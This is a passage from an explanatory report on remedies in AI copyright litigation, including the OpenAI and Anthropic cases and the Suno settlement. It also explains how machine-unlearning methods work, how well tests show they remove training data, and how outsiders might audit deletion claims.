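OpenAI's main defence is fair use. It also said in 2024 that the *Times* needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the examples, using prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use. If so, that weakens the claim that the articles are easy to extract, though Lemley and Cooper's figures suggest that even rare verbatim passages come from training. OpenAI could also argue that destroying a service so many people use for things other than news would be against the public interest. The US government supports OpenAI's fair use defence, according to Law360's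 *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*, and OpenAI would probably cite that support here too.

An older case gives OpenAI another argument. In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), freelance writers sued the newspaper for putting articles they had sold it for print into electronic databases without further permission. The Supreme Court held that this infringed their copyrights. The *Times* had warned that such a ruling would leave gaps in the historical record. Justice Ginsburg answered that the ruling did not have to lead to an injunction, and that the parties could agree on a way to pay the writers.

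The court has not yet reached the question of destroying the models. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that in early November 2026 the parties were waiting for Judge Stein to rule on fair use without a trial. Section 503(b) allows destruction only as part of a final judgment, so a decision on the models could be years away. By then OpenAI may have stopped using every model the *Times* tested, and the newspaper would have to show that the newer ones also incorporate its articles.

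Even if the *Times* wins on fair use, a court seems unlikely to order whole models destroyed. Deleting the training sets and blocking verbatim outputs would address most of the infringement the *Times* can prove, with far less harm to the public. Damages may be a greater risk to OpenAI. Rijo reports that the publishers in the litigation are suing over 10.8 million works, which would come to $8.1 billion at the statutory minimum of $750 each. The number of eligible works could be much smaller, because owners generally must have registered a work before the infringement, and the law counts all the parts of a compilation as one work.

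### What the settlements did

In the *Bartz* settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 480,000 pirated works, roughly four times the statutory minimum for each. It also agreed to destroy the files it had taken from two pirate libraries, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of the final judgment, unless it had a legal duty to preserve them. The settlement did not require Anthropic to delete, retrain or modify any version of Claude. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the settlement's approval to July 2026.

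These terms follow from Alsup's ruling, which left the authors with a claim only over how Anthropic had acquired and kept the books. At trial they could have asked the court to order the pirated files destroyed, but they had little basis for an order against the models.

In return, the authors gave up their claims over the listed works for conduct up to 25 August 2025, including past training. They kept their claims about later conduct and about outputs that copy their books, and Anthropic received no licence for the future. An author who believes that each new copy of the weights infringes could therefore still try to sue over copies made after that date. She would have to show that the weights contain her book and persuade a judge to disagree with Alsup about fair use.

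Warner Music sued Suno over training on its recordings. Under their agreement, announced in November 2025, Suno planned to launch new models in 2026 with licences from Warner, and to retire its existing models when the new ones launched. Users would need a paid account to download songs, and Warner's artists could choose whether to let Suno's users work with their voices and names.

Suno's agreement with Warner is similar to a court-ordered deadline to retrain, but it is tied to a product launch instead of a fixed date, so Suno could keep the old models running if the licensed ones were late. Suno also had a commercial reason to cooperate that no court could give it, because Warner was offering recordings it needed to train the replacement.

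A company can take a model out of service, or retire it, and still keep the weights. It could use them as the starting point for a new model, or train the new model on songs the old one had generated, and the announcement ruled out neither. A copyright owner who wants to prevent this has to negotiate terms covering the old weights and what the company may build from them.

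## How machine unlearning works and what each method guarantees

Larkfield could meet many of the novelist's demands if it could remove her book from the model and keep the rest. In machine unlearning, the developer tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never used certain data, without fully retraining it. Researchers call the data to be removed the forget set and the rest of the training data the retain set. In the novelist's case the forget set is one book, but a court might want Larkfield to remove the whole pirated collection.

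### The retrained model as the standard

In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), Cao and Yang defined the goal of unlearning as a system that gives the same answers as one retrained without the forget set, even when those answers are wrong. For example, if a model retrained without a particular novel would get its heroine's name wrong, the unlearned model should too. They measured this by completeness, the share of test inputs on which the two systems agree.

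This standard differs from not reciting the book. A retrained model might still summarise the plot because it had read reviews, or quote a famous line that appears on other websites, but it would lack the slight improvement in dialogue that came from the novel itself. Perfect unlearning would therefore remove both the memorised passages and the influence that can't be extracted as text, but keep anything the model could have learned elsewhere.

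Cao and Yang's method works for programs that learn by counting. Suppose a spam filter has seen 1,000 spam emails, 300 of which contain the word "prize". To unlearn one of those 300, the developer subtracts one from both counts, and the rate changes from 300/1,000 to 299/999. Retraining without that email would give the same rate. For one malware detector, retraining took more than a day and unlearning took less than a second. Cao and Yang thought that retraining might still be better when there is a lot of data to unlearn.

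A neural network keeps no such totals. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous steps produced, so the effect of one book mixes with the effect of everything that came after it. Training also involves chance, so there is no single retrained model to match. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore compares the range of models that unlearning and retraining could produce. Unlearning is exact if every possible model is equally likely to result from either process.

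Most methods settle for less than that. The table shows what the main families need and what they promise.

| Family | What the developer needs | What changes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharding | Data split among separate sub-models from the start | The affected sub-models | Same as retraining |
| Certified removal | Usually a simple model, plus random noise | The weights | A proved limit on the difference from retraining |
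| Approximate unlearning | Usually the forget set and a sample of other data | The weights | None |
| Filters and refusal training | Something to match against, or examples of refusals | Mainly the outputs | None about what the weights contain |

### Exact unlearning by sharding

Bourtoule and colleagues developed sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated (SISA) training, which reduces the computation needed for retraining by limiting how much of the model each piece of data can affect. The developer splits the training data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each one, with no exchange between sub-models during training. When a customer uses the service, the software combines all the sub-models' predictions by majority vote or averaging. To remove an item, the developer deletes it from its shard and retrains only that shard's sub-model.

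Suppose Larkfield had used 20 shards and put each book in one of them at random. Removing one novel would mean retraining one sub-model, or a twentieth of the work. If 20 authors asked at once, some of their books would share a shard. Any given shard escapes one deletion with a probability of 19/20 and escapes all 20 with a probability of (19/20)²⁰, or about 0.36. For K deletions, the expected number of shards to retrain is:

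S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ)

With 20 shards, 20 deletion requests would affect about 13 of them, and 60 requests would affect about 19. This fits the paper's finding that the savings from sharding disappear once there are about three times as many requests as shards. Deleting a collection of 200,000 books would affect every shard.

Larkfield could also handle the 20 requests one at a time, but it would then retrain a shard 20 times, which takes about as much computation as retraining everything once. If it waits and handles them together, it uses about a third less computation, but the books stay in the model while it waits.

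Even one novel could affect most of the shards if the developer cuts long texts into pieces before training. If Larkfield had scattered 64 pieces of the novel at random, it would have to retrain about 19 of the 20 sub-models. It would also have to find any copies of the same passages from other websites.

If Larkfield had grouped its data by source and kept the whole pirated collection in one shard, it could remove all those books by switching off one sub-model, with no retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest a similar grouping for a company that operates in several countries and expects more deletion requests from some than from others. They warn that grouping people who are likely to ask for deletion could make the system less fair to them. For Larkfield, switching off the sub-model would also mean losing most of the service's fiction at once. Even while in use, a sub-model trained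 only on novels might contribute little to other tasks.

Slicing saves some more time. The developer trains each sub-model on its shard in stages and saves the weights before each new stage. To remove a book, the developer retrains from the last version saved before the book was added. For a single request at a random point in the data, this makes retraining at most 1.5 times as fast on average. The developer also has to delete the versions saved after the book was added, because they were also trained on it.

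Sharding lowers accuracy because each sub-model sees only a fraction of the data. With 20 shards and 50 slices, the researchers handled 8 requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as with full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, they handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast and lost 19.45 points on one measure. Starting every sub-model from the same pretrained network made the drop in accuracy much smaller. But then the guarantee covers only the later training, so the pretrained network must not have been trained on the forget set.

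SISA offers the strongest guarantee available short of full retraining, but a developer cannot add SISA to a model after training. Larkfield trained a single model in June 2021, so it would have to retrain from scratch to get that guarantee. A chatbot built with SISA would also have to run every sub-model for each token it generates. Recent work such as *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still applies the method to image classifiers.

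### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, allowed a small difference from retraining, provided that the developer can prove a limit on it. Let T be any set of possible models, such as all those that can finish a certain sentence from the novel. The guarantee is:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(the unlearned model is in T) / P(the retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε

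The number ε (epsilon) sets how far apart the two probabilities may be. If ε is 0, they are equal and the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1, their ratio must stay between about 0.905 and 1.105. So if 10% of retraining runs would give a model that can finish the sentence, between 9.05% and 11.05% of unlearning runs may do so. Someone who inspects the model then learns almost nothing about whether it was ever trained on the book. If ε is 5, the ratio can reach 148, which guarantees very little. A looser version adds a small number δ (delta) to the upper limits to allow for rare cases in which the bound fails.

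The method that Guo and colleagues proved this for applies to linear models, which multiply each feature of the input by a weight and add up the results. With the kind of training they assume, the error forms a bowl with a single lowest point, and training finds that point. Removing one record shifts the bowl slightly. The developer can estimate the new lowest point in one jump, called a Newton step:

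new weights = old weights + H⁻¹Δ

Here Δ measures how much the removed record was pulling on the weights, and H is the curvature of the bowl for the remaining data. The jump lands exactly at the bottom of that bowl for least-squares regression, the standard way of fitting a line to data, and close to the bottom for other linear models.

A model can be almost identical to a retrained one and still reveal that a removed record was used in training. In one of the paper's examples, each training record has its own weight, which stays at zero if the record was never there. If imperfect removal leaves that weight at 0.001, anyone who looks at it can tell that the record was used. The developer therefore adds enough random noise during the original training to hide the error left by removal. The errors add up over repeated removals, so at some point the noise no longer hides them and the developer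 has to retrain.

This proof relies on convexity to ensure that there is only one lowest point. A large neural network has many low points, and retraining might end at one far from the old model. The calculation is also impractical for a large network because H has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is 64 quintillion entries.

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) extended certificates to neural networks with a different method, noisy fine-tuning. The developer continues training on the retain set only, limits the size of each update, and adds random noise to the weights at every step. Each step reduces any remaining influence of the forget set. After enough steps, the developer can prove an (ε, δ) bound without assuming that the loss has a single lowest point.

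The noise can also ruin the model's accuracy. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) applied the method to a small image classifier, whose accuracy fell from 88% to below 20%. Guessing among the ten categories would score 10%. Another 300 steps of ordinary training did not restore the accuracy. The certificate was still valid because it compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy process, so both can be equally bad.

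Dolgova and Stich also explain why it is hard for a method with this kind of guarantee to be both fast and accurate. Suppose a method is guaranteed to give nearly the same result from any starting weights, and produces an accurate model much faster than retraining. A developer could then start it from random weights and still get an accurate model. That would be a faster way to retrain, which contradicts the assumption that retraining takes longer.

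They add noise to one block of weights at a time and require the guarantee only for starting points about as far apart as the original and retrained models. This avoided most of the collapse on two small image datasets. But the certificate now depends on how far away the retrained model would be, which has to be estimated because the purpose of unlearning is to avoid retraining. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026), which adjusts the noise to the record being removed, fully certifies noisy training only for ridge regression, a form of least squares. Its conclusion describes the non-linear training of deep models as the main obstacle to going further.

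A proof that assumes exact numbers may also fail for the file a company releases, because computers round at every step. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check the finished file before release. Its main method covers a small final layer on top of a large network that stays fixed. If Larkfield had built its face recognition this way, training a general network on public images and fitting only the last layer to users' photographs, it could certify that it had removed a photograph. It could not do so if it had also used the photographs to train the network underneath.

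### Approximate unlearning of language models

Developers of large language models mostly use methods with no proved bound. The simplest is gradient ascent, which is ordinary training in reverse. It adjusts the weights to make the forget set less probable. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write the quantity to minimise as:

L_GA = average over the forget set of log π(y | x)

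Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the text y after the prompt x.

Gradient ascent lowers the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the novel's passages, and this logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. A retrained model would give the passages about the same low probability as any other unfamiliar prose, but gradient ascent can push their probability far below that. Because the same weights also produce ordinary English, the model's general ability can collapse.

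The usual protection is to train on the retain set at the same time. The developer minimises L_GA + λL_r, where L_r is a penalty for doing worse on the retain set and λ is the weight given to that penalty. The penalty can be the ordinary training error or a measure of how far the new model's predictions on the retain set have moved from the old model's. In practice the developer uses only a sample of the retain set, so abilities the sample does not cover may still get worse.

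Negative preference optimisation, introduced in 2024, slows the process down. It compares the current probability of a passage, π, with its probability in the original model, π_ref:

L_NPO = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log(π / π_ref))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting the developer chooses. At the start, the two probabilities are equal, and the method pushes the weights as hard as gradient ascent does. The push weakens as the passage becomes less likely. With β set to 1, it is about 2% as strong once the passage is a hundred times less likely than before. This makes collapse much slower, but the formula has no term for what a retrained model would do.

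Representation misdirection, also from 2024, works inside the network. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called representations, and passes them from layer to layer. The developer picks a random direction u and trains the model to produce that direction whenever it reads text from the forget set, while keeping its representations of other text as they were:

L_RMU = average of ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + λ × average of ‖h(retain text) − h_ref(retain text)‖²

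In this formula, h is the representation at a chosen layer, h_ref is that layer's representation in the original model, and c sets the size of the target. The later layers then receive noise instead of information about the novel, and the model tends to give nonsensical or unrelated answers.

Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by what their designers intend. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation are meant to remove the information from the weights. Representation misdirection is meant to suppress the information, so that the model does not use it even though the weights may still hold it. The survey reports growing doubt about whether the methods meant for removal achieve it.

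Researchers have since produced many variants. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) compares eleven methods, including a newer group that trains the model towards an edited version of its own predictions. It also proposes a way for a company to give a user evidence that it has honoured a deletion request. The company trains the unlearned model until it assigns the forget set a much lower probability than the original model did, by a factor of about 400 per token on average, and can then show the user this gap. The gap is evidence that the model's behaviour has changed, but it does not show that the text has been removed from the weights, because suppression would also produce such a gap.

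In *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, Xie, Zhang and Li (2026) prove that, for models trained with squared error, their method is about as accurate as any could be when the developer has only the old model, the forget set and a sample of the remaining data. They do not prove that it erases the forget set's influence. They designed it to correct the bias that bad data leaves behind, and they explain that this does not require the result to be independent of the forget set, whereas a privacy or copyright claim would.

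### Output filters and refusal training

A company can also leave the novel in the model and try to stop customers from seeing it. An output filter compares each answer with a list of protected texts and blocks or rewrites any match before it reaches the customer. Other filters check the prompt or add a hidden instruction not to discuss the subject. With refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples in which it answers "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. This changes the weights to teach the model a new response, but does not aim to erase the old text.

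If Larkfield uses a simple filter to block every answer that shares 50 consecutive words with the novel, no customer will receive such a passage through the service. This guarantee is narrow, because a copy with one word changed in every 40 would get past the filter. Stricter filters catch more copies but also block lawful quotations and reviews. Larkfield would also need to keep the novel, or some kind of fingerprint of it, to check answers against.

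Refusal training does not offer even that narrow guarantee, because a differently worded prompt may bring the old answer back. Anyone who obtained the weights could also undo the refusals by fine-tuning the model. Still, filters and refusal training are cheap and quick, so they are useful while a company prepares a better method.

A method's name does not always show that it is a filter. The second half of Tiwary and colleagues' proposal improves an unlearned model's answers by going back to the original model. The original model drafts an answer, and the software checks how much lower a probability the unlearned model assigns to it. If the difference is too large, the software rejects the draft, forbids its words, and has the original model write another. The answers stay fluent because the original model still writes them. If Larkfield used this method and called it unlearning, it would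 still be keeping the weights that contain the novel in service and copying them onto every new machine.

### Newer methods that aim at removal

Most approximate methods need the forget set while they run, which is awkward when the law requires the developer to delete it. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called RELOAD that avoids this. At the end of training, the developer saves the overall gradient, a list of how further training on the whole dataset would change each weight. When a deletion request arrives, the developer can erase the data at once, then compute the same list for the retain set and subtract it from the saved one. The result is the forget set's contribution to the gradient.

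RELOAD uses that result to take one step of gradient ascent and to find the weights most closely tied to the forget set. It resets those weights and trains the model again on retained data. On Llama 2 7B, RELOAD removed information about particular people in less than eight minutes, resetting or changing less than 7% of the weights. Resetting a weight destroys what it held, but a book's influence may be spread over many weights that RELOAD does not select, and the method gives no proven bound on what those weights still hold.

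In distillation, the developer first unlearns the novel with an approximate method, then trains a new network from random weights to imitate the unlearned model, keeping none of the old weights. The new network is much less likely to learn a passage that the old model still stores but never produces. Distillation doesn't guarantee that the novel's influence is gone, because the old model's probabilities carry more information than the words it outputs and may pass some of that influence on. It could also leave a legal problem, because under the presumption that Mukherjee and Chang propose, a court would treat the new model as tainted until Larkfield proved otherwise.

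A more reliable approach is to decide before training where risky data may go. In *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) first train a model on a protected version of the data, such as one altered so that nobody can link a record to the right person with a probability above 1/k. They then fine-tune the model on the original data to improve its accuracy. When someone asks for their data to be deleted, the researchers return to the protected model and repeat only the fine-tuning, without that person's data. They tested the method on tables of records and images.

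The guarantee is only as strong as the protection chosen at the start. If k is 10, the chance of correctly linking a record to a person is at most one in ten, however the company trains the model afterwards. But the protected model has still learned from an altered version of the deleted data, so this is not exact unlearning. The paper argues that data protection law requires no more than anonymisation. That argument may help Larkfield's user if the protection meets the EDPB's test. It doesn't help the novelist, because her novel is still her work after the personal details are removed.

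Adapters, the small sets of extra weights added in fine-tuning, can make it possible to remove the influence of books exactly. Larkfield could have trained its main model on licensed text and used the doubtful books only to train an adapter. Deleting the adapter would then leave the service with a model that was never trained on those books. If the adapter had been trained on several collections, Larkfield could train a new one without the unlawful books. The model would probably gain less from the books this way, since an adapter has far fewer weights than the main model.

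A developer can also reserve some of the main model's own weights, let the doubtful books update only those, and delete those weights if a claim succeeds. This isolates the books' influence less reliably than an adapter does, because the other weights train alongside the reserved ones and adjust to them, so they may pick up some of that influence indirectly. Both approaches require the developer to know which sources are doubtful before training starts. Larkfield knew that its books were pirated, but it trained one set of weights on everything, so it could use either approach only by training a new model.

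## What tests of unlearned models have found

Unless Larkfield retrains its model, it would have to rely on approximate unlearning, which comes with no proof that the novel is gone. The novelist could check whether it worked only by testing the model. Most methods stop a model from reproducing the text, but researchers have often recovered the information afterwards, which suggests that it remained in the weights.

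### What a test can measure

A test may check whether the model still outputs the data, whether anyone can recover the data from the weights, or whether the model behaves like one retrained without the data. A model can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, after refusal training, Larkfield's model might stop outputting the novel but still contain all of it. If Larkfield damaged the model so badly that it produced only gibberish, the novel might be gone, but the model would behave nothing like a retrained one.

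Checking outputs is the easiest test. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) calls it the weakest level of assurance, because a model can pass while retaining knowledge of the deleted data. Examining the weights reveals more, but *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, notes that this often requires access to the model's internals and more computation.

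The third comparison requires a model retrained without the forget set, and a company that had one would not need unlearning. Researchers make the comparison practical by adding a small amount of data in fine-tuning and then repeating only the fine-tuning, without the forget set.

### The TOFU and MUSE benchmarks

TOFU, a benchmark from 2024, consists of questions and answers about invented authors and their books. The tester fine-tunes a model on all of them, then uses an unlearning method to try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors don't exist, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else.

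MUSE uses real text from BBC news articles and the *Harry Potter* novels. It measures whether the model continues passages word for word, whether it can answer questions about their content, and whether membership inference can still detect them. It also measures how well the model answers questions on material it should keep, and how it performs after large or repeated removal requests.

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested six unlearning methods on the MUSE benchmark. The table gives some of their *Harry Potter* scores. A score of 100 would mean a perfect match with the real text or the right answer. The models were supposed to retain what they had learned from fan-written pages about the series.

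| Model | Reciting the novels | Reciting them after 4-bit compression | Questions on the novels | Questions on the fan pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0.0 | 17.9 | 2.9 | 44.2 |
| Negative preference optimisation with retain-set training | 0.4 | 66.0 | 13.4 | 58.6 |

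The retrained model still answers some questions about the novels, presumably because the fan pages cover the same story. The unlearned models score lower than the retrained model, which is an error under Cao and Yang's standard. An unusually low score on questions about a famous book may also reveal that someone asked for its removal.

On the membership test for the news articles, a retrained model scores 0 and the original model scored −99.8. The six unlearning methods scored between −94 and 107. Some left the articles about as detectable as before, while others overshot the retrained model's score.

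Results from 2026 are not much better. Tiwary and colleagues tested their eleven methods on TOFU against four criteria: forgetting, retained ability, leakage (whether an outsider can tell what the company removed), and whether the company could show the user evidence of the removal. No method passed all four. Seven passed on forgetting, but only one on retained ability, and that one failed on leakage.

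### Whether the information comes back

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a method has really removed that fact, the weights should look no different from how they would have looked had the true answer been 1949. In symbols, where θ is the original weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning and Y the answer:

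I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another.

Nobody can directly calculate how much unlearned information remains in a language model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of major events, and applied an unlearning method to all of them. They then trained the model briefly on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Any accuracy it regained on the rest had to come from information still in the weights, because the new training had not supplied those answers.

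Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, including representation misdirection and gradient ascent with retain-set training. They then briefly trained the unlearned models further. For facts learned in the main training, accuracy returned to at least 88% of the level that the original model reached after the same brief training. Stronger unlearning did not help much. In one experiment, they applied representation misdirection so strongly that the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25%, and the brief training still recovered the "removed" facts.

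Two controls make this finding convincing. In the first, the researchers trained a model on some of a set of invented birthdays it had never seen. Its accuracy on the rest rose to no more than 31.2%, when guessing among four options would give about 25%. In the second, they built a model in which they knew the birthdays were hidden but still present. Hiding the birthdays had lowered accuracy on them from 98% to 35%, and the test quickly brought it back to 83%.

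The methods did better on birthdays that the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, less than 35% of the accuracy came back. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes, which are easier to reverse. TOFU and MUSE both teach the forget set by fine-tuning, so they may make unlearning look more reliable than it would be for Larkfield, which used the novel in its main training.

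A model could pass this test and still contain the information, because an unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that training on some facts would not expose the rest. To use the test on the novel, an expert would also have to run it on a model that had never seen the book, for comparison, because someone who has read the first half can guess names and events in the second.

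Unlearned information can also return unintentionally. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested two methods and found that later training on unrelated data restored almost all of the earlier performance. Larkfield might therefore accidentally restore the novel by fine-tuning its unlearned model for a new feature. Doshi and Stickland also found that rewording the questions, or giving the model a few examples first, sometimes raised accuracy more than tenfold.

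Compression can have the same effect. To save memory, companies often round each weight to one of a small number of values, a process called quantisation. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the largest weight is 200 and 4-bit rounding puts the allowed values 25 apart, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. Unlearning usually changes the weights only slightly, to protect the model's other abilities, so the old and new weights often round to the same value. The compressed model is then close to a compressed copy of the original.

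Models unlearned with methods that try to protect their other abilities retained, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before 4-bit compression and 83% after it. Compression to 8 bits, which leaves values only about 1.6 apart in the same example, made little difference. Compression does not create the text, since the retrained model in the table recites no more of the novels after compression than before.

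Zhang and colleagues also tried a repair that makes larger changes to the parts of the network most closely tied to the forget set. It lowered the score for reciting the novels from 66 to 0 for the compressed model in the last row of the table. But when they combined the repair with gradient ascent, the model's score on a test of general factual questions fell from 6.7 to 0. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that the problem persists, with unlearned models keeping about 13% of the original's knowledge of the MUSE news articles before 4-bit compression and about 54% after.

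This is plausibly because the models still recognise the material they were meant to forget and have learned to respond to it with errors. Ren and colleagues review experiments in which a model was given a question about this material alongside an ordinary question and failed to answer either. The model's internal representations of the forgotten material also clustered together, far from those of material it had never seen. A model retrained without the forgotten material would not be expected to treat it differently from other unseen material.

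However, some apparent recoveries are false positives. The same survey describes a technique that adjusts the numerical form of the input until the model produces a chosen text. This technique can make a model output text it never learned, so its success is weak evidence of what the weights contain. Anyone who claims to have recovered the novel should run the same procedure on a model that never trained on it.

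### What distillation changed

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model that behaves exactly like a retrained one has lost the information. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a second one on English only. They then trained the first model to imitate the second until their outputs matched almost perfectly. When they gave both models some further training on Korean, the first learned it much faster, which showed that its weights had kept something useful for learning the language.

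A new network with random starting weights, trained to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The researchers therefore applied an ordinary unlearning method to models and distilled the results into new networks. These networks resisted relearning far better than models that had only gone through unlearning, and in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data.

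Distilling into an entirely new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one partially and repairing it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

If α is 0, the model doesn't change, and if α and β are both 1, the developer starts again from random weights. Raising α slows relearning but lengthens the repair. At the strongest setting tested, the model resisted relearning as well as a retrained one, and producing it took 60–80% as much computation as retraining. Other methods designed to resist relearning did much worse once the further training went on long enough.

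This is the most encouraging result so far, but it comes mostly from models with about 100 million parameters. On a model with two billion, the method lowered the score on a general-knowledge test by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers think they distilled that model on too little data. They also tested removing whole abilities, such as Korean or multiplication, which is different from removing one author's book.

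If replacing Larkfield's model cost $50 million, all of it for computing, the method would save a modest $10 million to $20 million. The developer also does not have to search its whole dataset for material to remove, but Larkfield would gain little from this because it already knows which collection it pirated.

### Damage to the model and repeated requests

Every unlearned model in the table answers fewer questions about the fan pages than the original, although the researchers wanted it to keep that material. The model retrained without the novels answers more of these questions than the original, so the loss comes from the unlearning methods.

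The damage from unlearning tends to spread to related subjects. According to Ren and colleagues, training a model to forget about theft may also remove its knowledge of bomb-making. If Larkfield removed one crime novel, its model might become worse at crime fiction in general. Benchmarks can miss this because they usually test material chosen in advance, and a company does not know beforehand what people will ask it to delete.

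Requests to unlearn more data also seem to leave clearer traces. In tests on TOFU, Tiwary and colleagues added a repair that made every method's leakage score match that of a retrained model. The repair had to improve the scores by 0.11 on average when the forget set was 1% of the data, but by about 0.25 when it was 5% or 10%. Larkfield's pirated collection would probably make up a substantial share of its training text.

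The damage to a model also accumulates over repeated unlearning requests. Ren and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which each request reduces the model's remaining usefulness by 3%. After 20 requests, the model would keep 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, of its original usefulness. They add that the real loss per request is often much greater than 3%. A company can instead go back to the original model each time and apply all the requests so far together, but it must then keep the original weights.

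Researchers found that applying an unlearning method to a random 5% of the forget set, the material to be removed, could score about as well as applying it to the whole set. This makes large removal requests look easier than they probably are. Since the method never processed the other 95%, it may be teaching the model to avoid a subject. That might satisfy a customer who doesn't want to see the material, but it is poor evidence that each author's book is gone.

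Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. In a 2025 survey, Ren and colleagues said they knew of no commercial product that openly offered unlearning.

### How removal can expose other people

Even perfect removal of a person's data can harm someone's privacy. If a company publishes the total of its users' salaries before and after one person leaves, anyone can subtract one total from the other to find that person's salary. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a deletion can also expose people who never asked for one.

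The simplest example uses the median, the middle value in an ordered list. Suppose five users are 31, 38, 44, 52 and 60 years old, and a service publishes the median, 44. The 60-year-old then asks for deletion, which leaves four ages. When the number of ages is even, the service publishes the lower of the two middle ones, so the new figure is 38. This is another user's age, and nobody could have learned it from the first figure.

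The median already reveals somebody's exact age, so a second example uses a figure that reveals much less. Suppose each record is a number, and a service publishes the total count of different numbers that occur 2, 5, 8, 11 times and so on, in steps of three. An attacker has contributed three copies of the number 7 and deletes two of them. If one other user also holds a 7, two copies remain and the published figure goes up by one. If nobody else does, one copy remains and the figure stays the same. By repeating this with other numbers, the attacker can discover what other users hold.

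Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger version for certain tasks. A service doing one of these tasks can publish a single answer with strong privacy protection, but if it then recomputes the answer perfectly after each deletion, an attacker can reconstruct almost the whole dataset. The attacker needs to control only a few records, and that number grows very slowly with the size of the dataset. The proof covers any method that meets the retraining standard, including retraining itself.

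These tasks are artificial, and the theorem does not show that anyone could reconstruct Larkfield's photographs from two versions of its model. The risk depends on someone seeing results from before and after a deletion, so it is greater for a company that releases both sets of weights than for one that replaces a hosted model.

Replacing the old model does not always remove the risk. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026), Zheng, Chen and colleagues studied small image classifiers after an unlearning method had removed one whole category. They could often identify that category from the unlearned model alone. In a face recognition system with one category per person, a similar test might reveal who had asked for deletion.

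In *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the definition of unlearning, which requires outputs to match those of a retrained model but does not limit what those outputs reveal. They propose adding differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the probability of any sequence of outputs the service publishes over time. For sums and some kinds of clustering, they can meet both requirements with little more error than privacy alone would cause. They do not offer a method for large language models.

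The possible leak gives a regulator reason to ask who can still see the old version. It doesn't justify Larkfield refusing deletion, because unlawfully keeping a user's photographs is a more certain harm.

### How an outsider could check

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can prove unlearning from the final weights alone. Each batch of training examples moves the weights by the average of the changes that its examples call for. If three examples call for changes of 2, 4 and 6 to a weight, the weight moves by 4. Three other examples that call for 3, 4 and 5 would move it by the same amount, so the resulting weight doesn't show which three were used.

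A dishonest company could use this to avoid unlearning. For every batch that contained the user's photograph, it would find a substitute batch with almost the same average. It could then present a training record that omits the photograph but leads to the weights it already has. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They conclude that neither the weights nor a training log is enough to prove unlearning, and that an auditor must verify which procedure the company actually ran.

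Researchers tested whether training records could be forged for a small network that reads handwritten digits. They drew batches at random, kept the best match, and reproduced individual training steps with errors of around one in a million. They did not forge the records of a large language model, which would require many more substitutions.

*The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a randomly chosen example is extremely unlikely to work as a substitute unless someone has engineered the data. It also cites earlier evidence that forged batches usually produce errors larger than the normal differences between computers. An auditor who reruns parts of the training might therefore catch a forgery.

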